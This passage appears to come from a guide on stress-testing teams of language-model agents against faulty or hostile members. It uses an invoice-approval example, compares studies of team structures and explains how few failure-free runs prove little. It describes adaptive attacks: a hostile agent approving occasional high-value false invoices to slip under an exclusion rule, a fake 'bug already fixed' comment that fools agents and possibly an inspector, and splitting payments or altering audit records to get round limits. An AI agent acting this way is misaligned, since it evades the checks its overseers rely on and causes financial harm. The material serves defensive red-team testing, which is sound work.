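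### Why a later study ranked the structures differently

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models. Huang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, and hierarchical teams again lost the least. With rewritten instructions, hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9.

Zhou and colleagues got a different ranking of team structures in October 2026. They ran more than 29,000 tests with newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 100 tasks such as using websites and repairing software. When they damaged, delayed or removed messages, flat teams completed 53.0% of the tasks, linear teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

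The two studies used the same names for different designs. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, several agents often worked on the same problem, so the agent in charge could compare a faulty answer with a sound one. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team, the supervisor depended on a single worker. Their flat team had a second route that carried the worker's findings directly to the agent making the final decision. This route raised the success rate by about 66 points when the ordinary message containing those findings disappeared, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the routes divided.

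Zhou and colleagues' study is not a strict replication, because the faults were in the messages rather than the agents. An incompetent worker would have sent the same mistake along both routes. Together, the results suggest that a structure helps when it gives the team another source for what the faulty part should have supplied. In the invoice team, forwarding agent 5's misreading to two colleagues would not help, but having agent 8 or 9 also read the invoice might.

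Changing the model made much less difference than changing the structure. On a set of matched tests, switching to the flat design rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%, because even a better model cannot use evidence it never receives.

### Make several agents fail together

A team of ten agents should tolerate three Byzantine ones, so the company should test it with one, two, three and then four. The test with four shows whether the team stalls or pays false invoices when it has more Byzantine agents than it can tolerate.

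There are 210 ways to choose four agents out of ten, and the company cannot test them all with every kind of fault. It should start with groups that have a reason to fail together, such as supplier A's four agents, which share a password, or the bribed agents 1 and 9. It should also test faults in the coordinator, because every agent depends on it.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's role matters as well as the number of faults. They tested one team on 50 arithmetic problems and made agents faulty by rewriting their instructions. The team solved 16% of the problems when only the solver was faulty, 14% when the solver and the critic of its answers were faulty, and 2% when the solver and the planner were faulty. The last two figures represent seven right answers and one, so the planner probably mattered more than the critic, but the test is too small to show by how much.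 When they altered the agents' messages instead of their instructions, the same two pairs of faulty agents led to scores of 14% and 12%, a difference of one problem.

Backups also need testing against faults they share with the original. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a linear team that fetched its evidence again after a failed check completed all 18 runs when only the original message was corrupt, but none when the same fault also affected the replacement. According to the documentation for *agentchaos sdk*, another fault-injection tool, faults that persist throughout a run can cancel the advantage of a robust design.

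### How little a small test proves

Suppose the team handles a hostile agent correctly in 25 runs out of 25. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. It includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n runs. If the observed rate is zero, this means

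p ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84)

For 25 runs, the upper limit is 3.84/28.84, or about 13%. A team that failed that often would still pass all 25 runs about 3% of the time. If the company then used the team for 1,000 invoices under the same conditions, as many as 130 could go wrong.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit of the true failure rate |
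|---|---|
| 25 | 13.3% |
| 73 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

Comparing two designs can take even more runs. If one succeeds 95% of the time and the other 90%, the company needs about 435 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if it tests both designs on the same invoices and they tend to succeed or fail together.

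These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Testing five invoices five times each gives 25 runs, but if one invoice is easy, all five of its runs may succeed for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues ran each task three times, so they calculated their confidence intervals using the task, rather than the run, as the unit. For the invoice company, adding different invoices is usually better than repeating the same ones.

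### Hostile agents that adapt

A larger sample gives a better estimate of how the team handles the hostile strategy in the test, but it doesn't show how the team would handle a different strategy, which a real attacker could choose. Suppose the company excludes any agent that fails at least three jobs out of ten. In a test, this rule catches 83% of agents that fail at random on 40% of jobs. An attacker that learns the rule could approve one false invoice in every ten, choosing the most valuable, and do the other nine jobs honestly. If it accidentally fails 5% of the honest jobs, the rule will catch it only about 7% of the time.

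The same problem affects tests of new defences. Huang and colleagues tried adding an inspector that read and corrected every message, and telling each agent to challenge the others' work. In one linear team, a coder with rewritten instructions had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two defences together raised it to 75.0. But the researchers did not report redesigning the faulty agent to get past the inspector. They had also found that a comment claiming someone had already fixed a bug could persuade agents in all six teams to accept faulty code. An attacker who knew about the inspector might try to fool it with a similar comment.

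Readers should treat good results against many hostile agents with the same caution. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents remained reliable with six malicious members, far more than the Byzantine bound allows. This result covers only the attacks that the researchers used, so it does not show that admitting six hostile agents is safe.

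Yang and colleagues add that many tests keep membership, communication routes and permissions fixed, while a live system may change them during a run. An attacker could wait until the company admits a new supplier or readmits a suspended agent, so the company should include such changes in its tests.

A more useful test gives a skilled tester the team's rules and a goal, such as getting the largest possible false payment approved. The tester can run the team repeatedly, changing tactics after each failure, and tries again when the company fixes a weakness. The company should report the largest loss the tester caused and how many attempts it took, rather than an average over all attempts.

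Even this shows only that an attacker could do at least that much damage, because a more skilled attacker might do more. A fixed limit, such as agent 10's €1,000 in unaudited payments, can set an upper bound on the damage. The tester can then concentrate on ways around the limit, such as splitting a payment or changing the audit record.
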